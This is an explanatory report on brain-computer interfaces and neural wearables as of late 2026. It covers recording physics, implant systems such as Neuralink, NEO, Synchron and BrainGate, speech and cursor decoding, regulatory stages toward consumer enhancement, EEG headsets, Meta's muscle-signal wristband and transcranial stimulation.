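# Neural implants for human enhancement: forecasts of the move from medical devices to consumer use

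## What is a neural interface, and what exactly is being forecast?

A neural interface is a device that connects the nervous system to a machine by recording or stimulating nervous activity. People wear some of these devices on the body. Surgeons place others, called neural implants, in, on or near the brain, sometimes by way of a blood vessel. The term brain-computer interface (BCI) is narrower. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Edelman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a BCI as decoding what a person intends and turning that into the action of a device, such as a cursor or a robotic arm.

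Only people with medical needs now receive implants. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out studies for Congress, expects this could change. GAO's *On the Horizon* (2026), a ten-year outlook on emerging technology, lists possible uses by healthy people, including flying military drones hands-free, gaining an advantage in video games and translating languages in real time. How plausible these uses are, and when they might become possible, depends first on what a sensor can pick up from the brain.

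### Electrical signals and distance

A neuron keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane, and input from other neurons raises or lowers it. When the voltage passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow through, and a short electrical pulse, called a spike, runs along the cell's output fibre. A spike lasts about 2 milliseconds, according to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013), which analyses the physical limits on recording from whole brains. The flow of charged atoms also changes the voltage in the fluid around the cell, and an electrode (a small metal contact) can measure that change if it is close enough.

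"Close enough" is very close. Right beside a neuron the spike measures 0.1 to 1 millivolt. In cat cortex and salamander retina, experimenters found that it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with every 28 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of distance. Meanwhile the electrode's own noise and the chatter of other neurons add fluctuations of 10 to 20 microvolts or more. The furthest neuron an electrode can detect is the one whose spike has just sunk to the level of the noise:

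r_max ≈ r₀ × ln(S)

Here r₀ is the 28 micrometres, and S is the ratio of the spike's voltage beside the cell to the noise. With S at 100, roughly the best that existing equipment achieved, the reach is about 130 micrometres. An electrode ten times quieter would reach only about 190 micrometres, because the logarithm grows slowly. Better amplifiers therefore help little, and engineers who want to record from more neurons have to put more electrodes in more places.

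Even within that range, detecting a spike is easier than telling which neuron fired it. *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?* (Pedreira, Martinez and colleagues, 2012) puts the limit for separating individual neurons at about 50 micrometres from the electrode. Spikes from neurons between 50 and about 140 micrometres away merge into a mixture, and those from farther away only add to the noise. The team simulated recordings with up to 20 nearby neurons and asked three experts to sort the spikes with standard software. The number of correctly identified neurons levelled off at 8 to 10. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that about 800 neurons lie within 130 micrometres of an electrode in mouse cortex.

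Sensors further away have to rely on a different signal, the voltage changes that neurons cause in one another. These are slower than spikes, and many of the large cells in the cortex stand parallel, so their currents add up. According to *Electrophysiological correlates of the BOLD signal for EEG‐informed fMRI*, the sum can be large enough to measure from outside the head, which is how electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity through the scalp. Bone conducts electricity badly, so the signal weakens and spreads sideways in the skull, and a scalp electrode records the average over a patch of brain centimetres wide. It can detect a change in the patch's rhythm but not which cells fired.

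### Where a device can sit

*Making a case for endovascular approaches for neural recording and stimulation* (Thielen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares electrodes by the surgery they need and the size of the area they record from. The table gives the paper's figures for the brain and also covers the wrist.

| Position | What placing it involves | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the cortex | Hole in the skull, usually a cut through the membrane around the brain; some tissue damage | Spikes of single neurons, from an area about 0.2 mm across |
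| On the surface of the cortex | Opening in the skull and the membrane | Combined activity of local groups of neurons, 0.5–5 mm |
| On the membrane (the dura) | Opening in the skull | Combined activity, 0.5–5 mm |
| In a blood vessel of the brain | Catheter through a vein, no open brain surgery | Combined activity, 1–2.4 mm |
| On the scalp | Cap or headset | Average over 1–3 cm |
| On the wrist | Wristband | Electrical activity of muscles |

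Researchers disagree about how much the dura affects recordings. Leaving it closed makes the operation easier and safer, but *Chronic subdural electrocorticography in nonhuman primates by an implantable wireless device*, a monkey study, reports clearly weaker signals from electrodes on top of it, especially at the high frequencies that BCIs use. *Signal quality of simultaneously recorded endovascular, subdural and epidural signals are comparable* (2018) reports no significant loss in signal-to-noise ratio and similar decoding accuracy from all three positions. Both can be right, since a weaker signal can have the same signal-to-noise ratio if the noise is also weaker.

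A blood vessel is the implant site with the most obvious appeal for a healthy person, because reaching it doesn't require opening the skull. Synchron makes a mesh tube carrying 16 electrodes, which doctors push through the jugular vein into a large vein that runs along the top of the brain, between its two halves. *Measuring motor intent for BCI control* (Chetty, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) compared this device with a scalp cap by recording from both at once in one man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. He could still use his legs, and he moved his ankles on cue. The centre of such a device lies on average 6.1 mm from the cortex, against 14 to 20 mm for scalp electrodes, and in most comparisons its signal changed more with movement. Blinks and jaw clenching disturbed the cap's signal, while the heartbeat disturbed the implant's.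 Neither recording distinguished left ankle movements from right. The size of the implant's advantage remains uncertain, because the study had one participant and some of its authors work for Synchron. The vein also limits where the electrodes can go, so they mainly pick up commands to the feet, as Edelman and colleagues note.

A wristband records electrical signals from muscles rather than from the brain, a method called electromyography (EMG). When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, the muscle fibres it controls fire too, which amplifies the signal. *From Muscle to Text with MyoText* (2026) gives 1 to 10 millivolts for these muscle signals, roughly ten times a spike measured beside its neuron. In a conference presentation titled *Demo*, Meta's research division described a wristband that recognises gestures without calibration for each wearer, and whose software was trained on thousands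 of people. The wristband works only if the brain's command reaches the arm, so someone with complete paralysis of the hand may have no signal to record. Because healthy people do have these signals, the wristband is a rival to any consumer implant for controlling computers.

### Recording, stimulation and the path of one command

Engineers often distinguish between devices that "read" the nervous system and devices that "write" to it. Devices that write send electrical, magnetic or ultrasound energy into tissue to change what the neurons do. An electrode needs more current the further it is from its target, and a large contact excites a large group of cells, including some the doctor may not want to stimulate.

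GAO counts more than 200,000 people who have had surgery for a stimulating implant, for instance to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Fewer than 70 people had used an implant that decodes brain signals to control a device as of September 2024. A forecast of "the number of people with neural implants" could start from either figure. Some devices both stimulate the brain and decode its signals. *Brain-Machine and Related Neural Interface Technologies* (National Academies, 2023) covers a 2022 workshop where the engineer Jennifer Collinger described volunteers who move a robotic hand with recorded brain signals while touch sensors on the hand control stimulation of the brain's sensory area. The artificial touch improved their grasping.

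The forecasts about controlling computers mostly concern implants that record brain activity. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one such implant in a man with ALS who is paralysed and can barely speak intelligibly. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the speech area of his motor cortex, which turned out to carry signals for the hand as well. To move a cursor, he imagines moving his right hand.

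Equipment connected by wires through his skin measures the voltage at each of the 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second. Software removes the slow waves and keeps the frequencies at which spikes appear. It then calculates two numbers per electrode for every slice of 10 to 20 milliseconds: how often the voltage crossed a threshold, and how much power the signal contained. The result is a list of 512 numbers, x, which changes many times a second. The decoder, the software that translates such lists into commands, turns them into a speed and a direction. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

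v = Wx + b

where v is the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity, W a table of weights and b a constant. The computer moves the cursor accordingly, the man sees where it goes, and he adjusts what he imagines. A separate decoder watches for the pattern that means a click.

The weights come from calibration, in which he imagines moving towards targets on the screen and the software looks for the weights that best link the recorded activity to the known direction. According to *Less is more*, virtually all implanted cursor systems work this way, with velocity as the output. The signals drift, so he recalibrates every day. When the team replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that also uses activity from preceding moments, the average time he needed to gain control of the cursor fell from 2 minutes to 0.8 minutes.

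Researchers measure the outcome as an information rate, in bits per second. His rate was 2.9 on a grid of 196 squares. Picking one square out of 196 conveys about 7.6 bits, so this amounts to roughly one correct choice every 2.6 seconds. The machine detects an imagined hand movement, not the wish to open an email.

### Medical use, enhancement and consumer use

Medical use means treating a condition or replacing a lost function. Enhancement means use by someone without a relevant medical condition, to do something better than they otherwise could. Consumer use means that healthy members of the public buy the device for non-medical reasons, outside trials. Enhancement does not require consumer use. For example, an army could give healthy soldiers implants to help them fly drones, even if the implants were not sold to the public.

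Whether typing by thought counts as treatment or enhancement depends mainly on who uses it. The man in Card and colleagues' study also has a speech decoder, which turns his attempts to speak into text at an average of 56 words per minute. He managed 6.3 with his earlier aid, a mouse that he steered with his head. For him the implant restores conversation. GAO gives a similar example of enhancement, noting that hands-free typing could let a person without paralysis work faster. But that person can already type and speak, so the implant would add another way to communicate, which could bring speed, free hands, or very little benefit. A trial in paralysed people can therefore show a large medical benefit while leaving the value for a healthy person almost unmeasured.

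Some uses also fall between medical treatment and enhancement. GAO sketches a sequence in which patients with an approved implant begin to use it for augmentation too, and people without medical needs later ask for one. Convention partly determines whether a slight weakness of the hand counts as a medical condition, so a forecast about "healthy people" is vague too.

### The stages of development and five different events

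In the United States, engineers first test an implant on the bench and in animals. To try it in people, they need an investigational device exemption, which is permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use an unapproved device in a study. A feasibility trial with a handful of participants then checks whether the device is safe and works at all. A larger pivotal trial supplies the evidence for a request to sell it, which for the highest-risk devices goes through premarket approval. Insurers decide separately whether to pay for it.

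The permissions at each stage can be narrow. The participant in Card and colleagues' study could at first use his system only when a researcher was there to connect it. On day 281 after surgery, an amended exemption allowed his carers to connect it, and his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. Wearable devices have a much shorter route to market. According to the National Academies, US law requires no proof of safety or effectiveness before sale if the maker claims no medical benefit.

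Forecasts about neural implants tend to run together five events:

1. Approval for patients: a regulator allows a company to sell an implant for a named medical condition.
2. The first implant in a healthy person: one surgeon operates on one person who has no medical reason for it.
3. Off-label use: a doctor uses an approved implant for a purpose or a patient that the approval does not name.
4. Approval for healthy people: a regulator allows a company to sell an implant for enhancement.
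5. Purchase by many: healthy people buy implants in large numbers.

These need not happen in this order. A research team, or a scientist experimenting on himself, could put an implant in a healthy person before any regulator approves one for patients, since this takes only one volunteer, one surgeon and, depending on the country, an ethics committee. Off-label use requires an approved device, but it could begin within months of approval. It might also be routine, for example treating a patient with a slightly different form of paralysis, so a question about off-label use has to state whether the recipient is healthy.

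Approval for healthy people is harder because of the surgery. The risks are much the same for everyone, but a person who cannot speak stands to gain far more than a person who can. Evidence from patients does not settle whether the smaller gain justifies the risk, so a company would probably need new trials with healthy volunteers. According to GAO, some ethicists think that weighing augmentation against risk involves subjective value judgments outside the scope of the FDA's existing review. If they are right, approval could have to wait for a change in the rules, however good the technology becomes.

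Whether many people buy implants depends on things that approval doesn't provide, such as an acceptable price, enough surgeons, and a device people want more than a wristband. GAO suggests that if insurers cover implants for patients, investors may put more money into the field and the cost of developing implants for augmentation may fall. That process could take decades or stall. A forecast that a healthy volunteer will receive an implant by 2030 is therefore compatible with a forecast of no mass market before 2060. A forecast that "many" people will buy implants can be checked only if it specifies a number and a country.

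## How far have brain implants got by the end of 2026?

Stimulating implants are an established treatment for people whom other treatments have failed. According to GAO, more than 200,000 people have received them for conditions such as Parkinson's disease or epilepsy. In deep brain stimulation, the best-known type, a surgeon places a thin lead with a few contacts deep in the brain, and a pulse generator in the chest supplies the current. The FDA approved it for tremor in 1997. The doctor can adjust the current until the tremor subsides, so the treatment doesn't need to decode brain signals.

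GAO's other figure, for September 2024, is fewer than 70 people with implants that decode brain signals. Neuralink had operated on two people by then. In November 2026 the company put its total at more than 30, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. That increase alone brings the worldwide count to nearly 100. A few dozen people have received an implant called NEO in Chinese trials, most of them since GAO's count, and academic groups have added others. A reasonable estimate for the end of 2026 is therefore 120 to 160 people. More than a thousand people still have a stimulating implant for every one with a decoding implant.

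The estimate covers everyone who has ever had a decoding implant for long-term use, including people who have since died or had it removed. It leaves out patients who had recording electrodes on the brain for a few minutes or days during treatment for something else.

Neuralink's feasibility trials have places for up to 44 people, so they alone would not take the company far beyond its present total. ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice* reported that the US trial, PRIME, would include about five people, but registry data on the website of Veeva, a software company, now list 15. Veeva lists seven places in the British trial, and UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that all seven are filled. Another ten places are in the United Arab Emirates, six are in a speech trial called VOICE, and up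 to six are in Canada, where Dominguez Cerezo's *Neuralink's brain-computer interface trial recruiting in Canada* reports a follow-up of up to six years.

### The main systems

Forecasts of brain-computer interfaces mostly refer to six systems.

| System | Position of the electrodes | Channels | People | Stage in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | Inside the cortex, on flexible threads | 1,024 | More than 30 | Feasibility trials; permission for a US pivotal trial | Company statements |
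| Neuracle NEO | On the dura | 8 | A few dozen | Approved in China | Regulator's notice, university reports |
| Synchron Stentrode | In a vein | 16 | 10 in its first two trials | Two feasibility trials completed | Papers and company statements |
| Paradromics Connexus | Inside the cortex | 421 | First person in June 2026 | Early feasibility trial | Company statements |
| Precision Neuroscience Layer 7 | On the surface of the cortex | 1,024 | Dozens, for short periods | FDA clearance for up to 30 days | Papers and company statements |
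| BrainGate | Inside the cortex, on rigid needles | 256 in the latest speech work | 14 by 2021, more since | Academic feasibility trial, running since 2004 | Journal papers |

The number of channels needed depends on the task. Eight are enough to detect that someone wants to close a hand, while the best speech decoders use a few hundred. Neuralink's and Paradromics' implants send signals wirelessly through closed skin, whereas BrainGate participants have sockets on their heads and cables running to external equipment. The best published results come from these wired systems, which healthy customers would be least likely to accept.

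Synchron's 16-electrode implant can do less than arrays placed inside the cortex, but the company has shown many everyday uses for it. GAO describes a man with ALS who in 2025 used a wireless implant inserted through a neck vein to send a text message, play music, turn on lights, start a robotic vacuum cleaner and feed his dog. These tasks need only a pointer or a selection signal. Synchron has since had electrode failures and a pause in enrolment.

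Precision Neuroscience makes a film, thinner than a hair, that surgeons lay on the brain. In April 2025 the FDA cleared it to record brain activity for up to 30 days, but not as a long-term implant. Surgeons have mainly placed it in patients who were already having brain operations, which lets the company collect data from many people quickly.

Paradromics is at an earlier stage than Neuralink. The FDA allowed its Connect-One trial in November 2025, and surgeons implanted the first device in June 2026. According to UC Davis' *Connect-One*, the trial is meant to gather preliminary safety information, and the device is intended to help people who have lost their speech communicate and people with severe paralysis of the arms control a computer. In October 2026, Paradromics announced that the FDA no longer required participants to live within four hours' drive of one of the trial's three hospitals,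 which should make recruitment easier.

### One approval and one pivotal trial

China's medical regulator approved NEO in March 2026. Chu (2026), in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, calls it the world's first invasive BCI system approved for clinical use. That is true of devices that turn brain activity into commands for a machine, but an American epilepsy implant that detects the start of a seizure and delivers a pulse to stop it has had FDA approval since 2013.

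When a NEO user imagines grasping something, the implant detects the change in brain activity through the dura, and a computer inflates a glove that closes the hand. The approval covers people aged 18 to 60 who are paralysed from a spinal cord injury in the neck and cannot grasp but still have some upper-arm movement. It does not cover typing or speech, patients with ALS, or use by healthy people.

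Tsinghua University, which developed the system with the company Neuracle, announced early results in January 2024. After three months of training at home, the first participant could use the glove to drink without help, with a grasp accuracy of more than 90%. The trials before approval involved a few dozen people. That can be enough to show that the glove improves patients' grasp, since hardly anyone with such an injury recovers a grasp by chance, but it is a weak basis for judging rare harms. If a complication affects one person in a hundred, there is only about a 26% chance that it will occur at least once in a trial with 30 participants. This uncertainty may be acceptable for a paralysed patient, but a regulator considering healthy users would have much less benefit to weigh against it.

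The United States has not approved any implant of this kind. On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed it to start LINK, which the company describes as the first US pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. People with ALS may be eligible. Silverman notes that the announcement did not specify the number of participants, the length of the study or its end date. According to *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), an automated news digest from AiSeek, LINK will test how safe and reliable the implant is and how well participants control digital devices by imagining hand movements, and will follow them until 24 months after surgery.

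If Neuralink operates on its last participant in late 2027 and waits for the full two years of data, it cannot apply for US approval before late 2029. It could apply much sooner if the FDA accepts a main result at six or twelve months and receives the remaining data later.

In a two-year study of people with ALS, the disease also keeps advancing. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) describes one person who used an implant at home for seven years. The person used it more as they lost control of an eye-tracking device, began using it less after six years, and stopped when control of the implant became unreliable. The team found no sign of a technical fault, but the brain signals had weakened. A decline in performance during LINK could likewise come from the disease, which would make the implant look less durable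 than it is.

### Speech

Researchers measure speech decoders by speed, vocabulary and word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words the person meant to say. In the standard test the participant tries to say a sentence shown on a screen, so the researchers know what the output should be.

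Teams at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Stanford and UC Davis set the successive records in this field. Each row of the table describes one participant.

| Year and team | Electrodes | Words per minute | Word error rate | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, UCSF | 128, on the cortex | 15 | 26% | 50 |
| 2023, Stanford | 128, in the cortex | 62 | 24% | 125,000 |
| 2023, UCSF | 253, on the cortex | 78 | 25% | 1,024 |
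| 2024, UC Davis | 256, in the cortex | 32 | 2.5% | 125,000 |
| 2026, UC Davis | 256, in the cortex | 56 | Under 1% | 125,000 |

Speed has hardly changed since 2023 and is still well below the 150 or so words per minute of ordinary conversation, but accuracy has improved. At an error rate of 24%, almost every sentence contains a mistake, while at 1%, about nine in ten 11-word sentences are entirely correct.

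The 2026 figures come from Card and colleagues, whose participant, Casey Harrell, is in the BrainGate2 trial. Their study also provides the strongest evidence so far of use outside a laboratory. Over nearly two years, Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences, almost 2 million words, and rated 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct. This rating is less strict than the laboratory test, since a sentence with one wrong word may still count, but it applies to things he wanted to say. At his average speed, 2 million words take a little under 600 hours, so for most of the 3,800 hours he was listening, thinking, using the cursor or leaving the system on in case he needed it.

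According to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026), the 2024 version of the system already had 97% accuracy, which means much of the progress between the two papers was in reliability and in Harrell's freedom to use it without researchers. Harrell is only one participant, so it is unknown how many other people would do as well. He also tries to speak aloud when he uses the system, and a person who has lost their speech areas to a stroke may not be able to do that.

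Healthy users would presumably want a speech implant that works silently. In 2025 a Stanford team tested this with four BrainGate participants, who imagined sentences instead of trying to say them. At best, the system decoded about 74% of words correctly with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Imagined speech produced a similar pattern of activity to attempted speech in the motor cortex, but a weaker one.

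The companies have so far demonstrated speech without releasing the measurements needed for a comparison. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first participant, a woman in her 60s with a motor neuron disease, had chosen her own words, answered open questions and talked with her grandchildren on the phone. The company quotes two messages that the system decoded without error, but it gives no speed, error rate or vocabulary size, and two selected examples cannot establish these. It also reports that brain activity differs between attempted and imagined speech, which would help a decoder avoid decoding private thoughts. The trial's lead investigator, David Brandman, also implanted Harrell's arrays, so the two projects share some expertise.

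Neuralink has shown its VOICE system turning imagined speech into audible words, in a copy of the voice the participant had before the illness. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the peer-reviewed data are still to come.

All the systems in the table write text, which a computer can then read out. Another approach turns brain activity directly into sound, so the user can change pitch, stress a word or interrupt someone. UC Davis researchers first reported this with Harrell's arrays in 2025, when listeners understood just under 60% of the words. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes the team's new conference results from November 2026. A 46-year-old man's brain signals became intelligible speech, and a 58-year-old trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS sang a musical scale.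 According to the newspaper's AI-generated summary, the delay was 10 milliseconds and a reanalysis raised the share of intelligible words to 94%. The reanalysis used signals that had already been recorded, and outside experts told the newspaper that real-time tests are still necessary.

### What language models add

The first stage of a BrainGate-type speech decoder is a neural network that uses electrode measurements to estimate, about every 80 milliseconds, how likely it is that the person is trying to make each of the 39 sounds of English. These estimates are often wrong. If the network misidentifies one sound in ten and an average word has four sounds, about a third of all words will contain an error.

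The second stage uses a language model, software that has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. It looks for the sentence with the highest score:

score(W) = log P(signals | W) + α × log P(W)

W is a candidate sentence. The first term measures how well its sounds fit the recorded brain activity, and P(W) is the probability of the sentence in ordinary English. The engineers choose α, which sets how much weight the language model gets.

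Suppose the signals fit "a cup of key" slightly better than "a cup of tea", by a ratio of 5 to 4. If "a cup of tea" is a thousand times more common in English, then with α = 1 it is favoured by 800 to 1. The UC Davis system does this in two steps. A small, fast model that stores the frequencies of short word sequences produces a list of candidates, and a large language model like those behind chatbots then ranks them.

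Language models are a large part of why decoders can offer a 125,000-word vocabulary with only 256 electrodes. They help most with predictable sentences, and little with an unusual surname, a password or a line of computer code. With a language model, a mistake can be a fluent sentence the user never intended rather than a garbled word, and a listener has no way to notice. Users therefore need a chance to check the text before sending it. Direct voice synthesis, with its 10-millisecond delay, has to produce each sound before the rest of the sentence exists, so it can use far less context from the sentence.

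AI's second role is to reduce the time a new user spends training the decoder. GAO says earlier systems needed time-consuming calibration to each person's brain signals, and it expects AI to make control faster and more flexible. Speech decoding is still some way from that. Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* calls the need to collect data patient by patient a major barrier to wide use. Electrodes land in slightly different places in each brain, so a decoder trained on one person does not work on another without adjustment.

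More recordings may help to solve this. Sergey Stavisky, a leader of the UC Davis team, told UC Davis Health that Harrell's 3,800 hours are, as far as the team knows, by far the largest recording from one brain at the level of single neurons. However, a decoder that works straight after surgery would probably require data from many people. Meta made a wristband decoder that works immediately for new wearers by recording thousands of people, and no implant maker has access to more than a few dozen.

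Speech is easier to decode when the vocabulary is small. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* (2023) describes a man with ALS who operated a computer with six spoken commands, through electrodes on the surface of his cortex. Median accuracy was 90.59% over three months, during which the researchers did not recalibrate the decoder. Six commands are enough to move through a menu, and such a system might suit a user who cares more about reliability than speed.

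### Cursor control and typing

Cursor control is the older achievement. In 2018, *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis* described three people with implanted arrays who used an ordinary tablet computer and its standard apps. One of them had received the implant 2.75 years earlier. Since then, progress has mostly meant that people use such systems for longer and need less help. ALS News Today reported that Neuralink's first three participants had used their implants for more than 4,900 hours over a combined 670 days, an average of more than seven hours a day each.

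Speeds are hard to compare between groups. In 2024 Neuralink reported 8 bits per second for its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, a company record from its best session. In *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, Singer-Clark and colleagues at UC Davis measured 2.9 bits per second for Harrell, using electrodes that surgeons had placed for speech.

People with implants can also type without a cursor. BrainGate researchers at Stanford reported in 2021 that a paralysed man wrote 90 characters a minute by imagining handwriting, while a decoder recognised each letter from its pen strokes. More recently, a BrainGate group at Mass General Brigham and Brown University had two paralysed participants attempt the finger movements of typing on a normal keyboard. The faster one reached 22 words per minute with a word error rate of 1.6%. That is less than half of Harrell's speed with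 speech, but the person can type silently around other people.

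## What can neural devices do without surgery?

Healthy people wearing a wristband can enter text nearly as fast as one paralysed person did through an implant. That person, the faster of two who typed this way, reached 22 words per minute, which Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* compares with the average speed of texting on a phone. For the wristband, Kaifosh and Reardon (2025), in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, measured a median of 20.9 words per minute in 20 people who had no real experience with the device.

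Many companies already sell neural devices to healthy people. The *Neurotech consumer market atlas*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, covers 271 companies that work only on neurotechnology, 153 of them on non-medical products. Nearly 64% of these 153 rely on EEG, about 9% use electrical stimulation, 5% measure blood oxygen with light, and 2% record muscle signals. None makes implants. The atlas counts companies rather than customers, and leaves out general technology firms such as Meta. According to the atlas, investment in the sector far exceeds revenue.

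### EEG headbands and earphones

Muse makes an EEG headband and Emotiv makes EEG earphones, the MN8. Such products have a few electrodes that touch the forehead, scalp or ears. Software splits the voltage they record into frequency bands and measures the strength of each. The rhythm at 8 to 12 cycles per second, for example, gets stronger when a person relaxes with closed eyes. An app then turns these measurements into a score for calm, focus or sleep.

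The electrodes are a weak point. Laboratories usually put gel or salt water under them, which gives the clearest signal, but the gel or water dries out. Dry electrodes are more convenient, but Levy (2024), in *The Evolving Landscape of Non-Invasive EEG Brain-Computer Interfaces*, lists poorer signals, more noise and less comfort among their drawbacks. Blinks and muscle movements also disturb the recording, and because a headband sits over the forehead muscles, a frown can change a "focus" score.

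Even a clean recording is hard to interpret. In *Broadening the mind*, Schneegass, Wilson and colleagues write that researchers can estimate mental workload, stress and emotion under controlled conditions, but that nobody yet knows whether a person who is good at their job should show high or low mental activity in daily life.

EEG can also control a computer. The fastest systems usually show letters that flicker at different rates, and software identifies the letter the user is looking at by detecting the matching rhythm in the visual cortex. Kaifosh and Reardon put the information rate of EEG spelling systems at 100 to 300 bits per minute, compared with 528 for writing with their wristband. Since the user has to look at each flickering letter, an eye tracker could do much the same without touching the head.

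### Typing decoded by a scanner

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the brain's electrical currents produce. The skull hardly distorts these fields, so MEG gives a sharper picture than EEG.

In one laboratory experiment, 35 volunteers memorised short sentences and typed them on a keyboard while researchers recorded their brain activity with EEG or MEG. A neural network then reconstructed the text from the recordings. It got an average of 32% of the characters wrong with MEG (19% for the best participants) and 67% with EEG. If errors fell at random, an error rate of 32% would leave about one five-letter word in seven fully correct.

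The participants moved their fingers, so the experiment does not show that a scanner can decode typing that a person only imagines. The equipment is also far from a consumer product, because a conventional MEG scanner fills a magnetically shielded room and the person has to keep their head still inside it. For people who can type, a keyboard already records every keystroke accurately.

### Wristbands that read muscle signals

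In 2017, Facebook promised typing by thought. The company, now called Meta, sells a wristband that reads commands from the arm. The research version has 48 metal pins that form 16 recording channels, and it samples the signal 2,000 times a second.

The main difficulty was that the same gesture produces different signals in different people, and even in one person after they take the band off and put it back on. Kaifosh and Reardon trained a separate decoder for each of 100 people. For 98% of them, their own decoder beat all 99 others. The team then trained shared decoders on recordings from many people and tested them on people whose data they had not used. For handwriting, the share of wrong characters roughly followed this curve:

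E ≈ 2.1 + 26.1 × N^(−0.36)

E is the error in per cent and N is the number of people in the training data, in hundreds. (The formula leaves out a model-size term that is negligible for the largest model.) The formula gives an error of about 45% with 25 people, 28% with 100, and 8% with 6,500. Nobody has tested whether implants follow a similar curve. If they did, their makers would still be at the high-error end, with a few dozen users each.

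The team then let new users control a computer with the shared decoders. The table gives median results.

| Task | New users | Wristband | Ordinary device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor along a line to a target | 17 | 1.51 seconds per target | 0.68 seconds with a laptop trackpad |
| Making finger and thumb gestures | 24 | 0.88 per second | 1.45 per second with a game controller |
| Writing text with an imaginary pen | 20 | 20.9 words per minute | 36 words per minute on a phone keyboard |

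Every user completed every trial, although a supervisor coached some on the harder ones. The ordinary device was faster each time, but the wristband leaves the hands empty, which could matter to someone walking down the street in smart glasses. Adding 20 minutes of a person's own recordings cut the median handwriting error by 16%.

The wristband went on sale in the United States on 30 September 2025 as part of the Meta Ray-Ban Display, a $799 set that includes glasses with a small screen. Meta (2025) reports that the decoder was built with data from nearly 200,000 people, and that the band processes the raw muscle signals itself and sends only events such as a click to the glasses. Jaloza (2026), in *CES 2026*, later announced handwriting for users in an early access programme, and heise online's *Meta Ray-Ban Display finally support neural handwriting recognition* reports that all owners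 now have it.

Meta supplies its wristband with the Ray-Ban Display glasses, and sales so far are small. Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that 84,000 pairs of these glasses shipped in 2025, or about one in every hundred AI glasses by Omdia's figures. Limited supply was part of the reason, since Jaloza described waiting lists well into 2026 and a pause in the launch abroad. According to Henderson's *Meta Ray-Ban Display finally coming to the UK and Europe* (2026), the glasses reached the UK and other regions only on 13 October 2026. Most buyers still choose models without a display, which made up 96% of the AI glasses shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Tang's *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Sales also don't measure how many people wanted the wristband,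 because it comes with the glasses.

### Does the wristband count as a neural interface?

The band arguably counts as a neural device because a muscle repeats the output of its motor neurons, spike for spike. Kaifosh and Reardon could pick out what appear to be the signals of single motor neurons during very slight movements. The band can also detect a command that produces no visible movement, which a mouse cannot do. Researchers at the University of Utah are testing it with people who have ALS, muscular dystrophy or the effects of a stroke.

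The argument against calling the wristband a neural device is that a keyboard also registers the brain's commands, once the muscles have carried them out. The wristband detects them a fraction of a second earlier and needs no key, but it cannot detect anything the brain does not send to the arm, such as a plan, an unspoken word or a lapse of attention.

The wristband qualifies as a neural interface under the broad definition, since motor neurons are part of the nervous system, but it is not a brain-computer interface because it doesn't record from the brain. CFG also includes muscle sensors in its count of neurotechnology.

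Consumer neurotechnology has arrived whether or not the wristband counts as a neural interface, because people could buy EEG headsets years before the wristband existed. The wristband's status matters for the narrower claim that tens of thousands of healthy people own a neural interface for controlling a computer. If the wristband counts, that claim became true within months of its launch. Otherwise, only EEG headsets could make it true, and people mostly buy those to monitor themselves. A forecast about "neural interfaces" that leaves the wristband's status open could therefore be judged right or wrong depending on the definition used.

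### Does stimulation make healthy people think better?

Transcranial electrical stimulation sends a weak current, usually 1 to 2 milliamperes, between pads on the scalp. The current flows steadily in the direct-current form (tDCS), while in the alternating-current form (tACS) it changes direction in time with a brain rhythm that researchers want to strengthen. Both forms make neurons slightly more or less ready to fire, but the current is too weak to make a resting neuron fire. In 2018 Mihály Vöröslakos and colleagues found, partly by measuring in human cadavers, that skin, other soft tissue and bone divert about 75% of the current away from the brain.

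Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil against the head to produce a brief magnetic pulse, which passes through the skull and induces enough current in the cortex to make neurons fire. Doctors use TMS to treat depression, but it requires a heavy coil and a large power supply.

Researchers test these methods against sham stimulation, in which the participant feels the same tingling or hears the same clicks but receives little or no real stimulation. They express the result as an effect size:

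d = (average score with stimulation − average score with sham) / standard deviation

With d = 0.2, the average stimulated person would score better than 58% of the sham group, and with d = 0.7, better than 76%.

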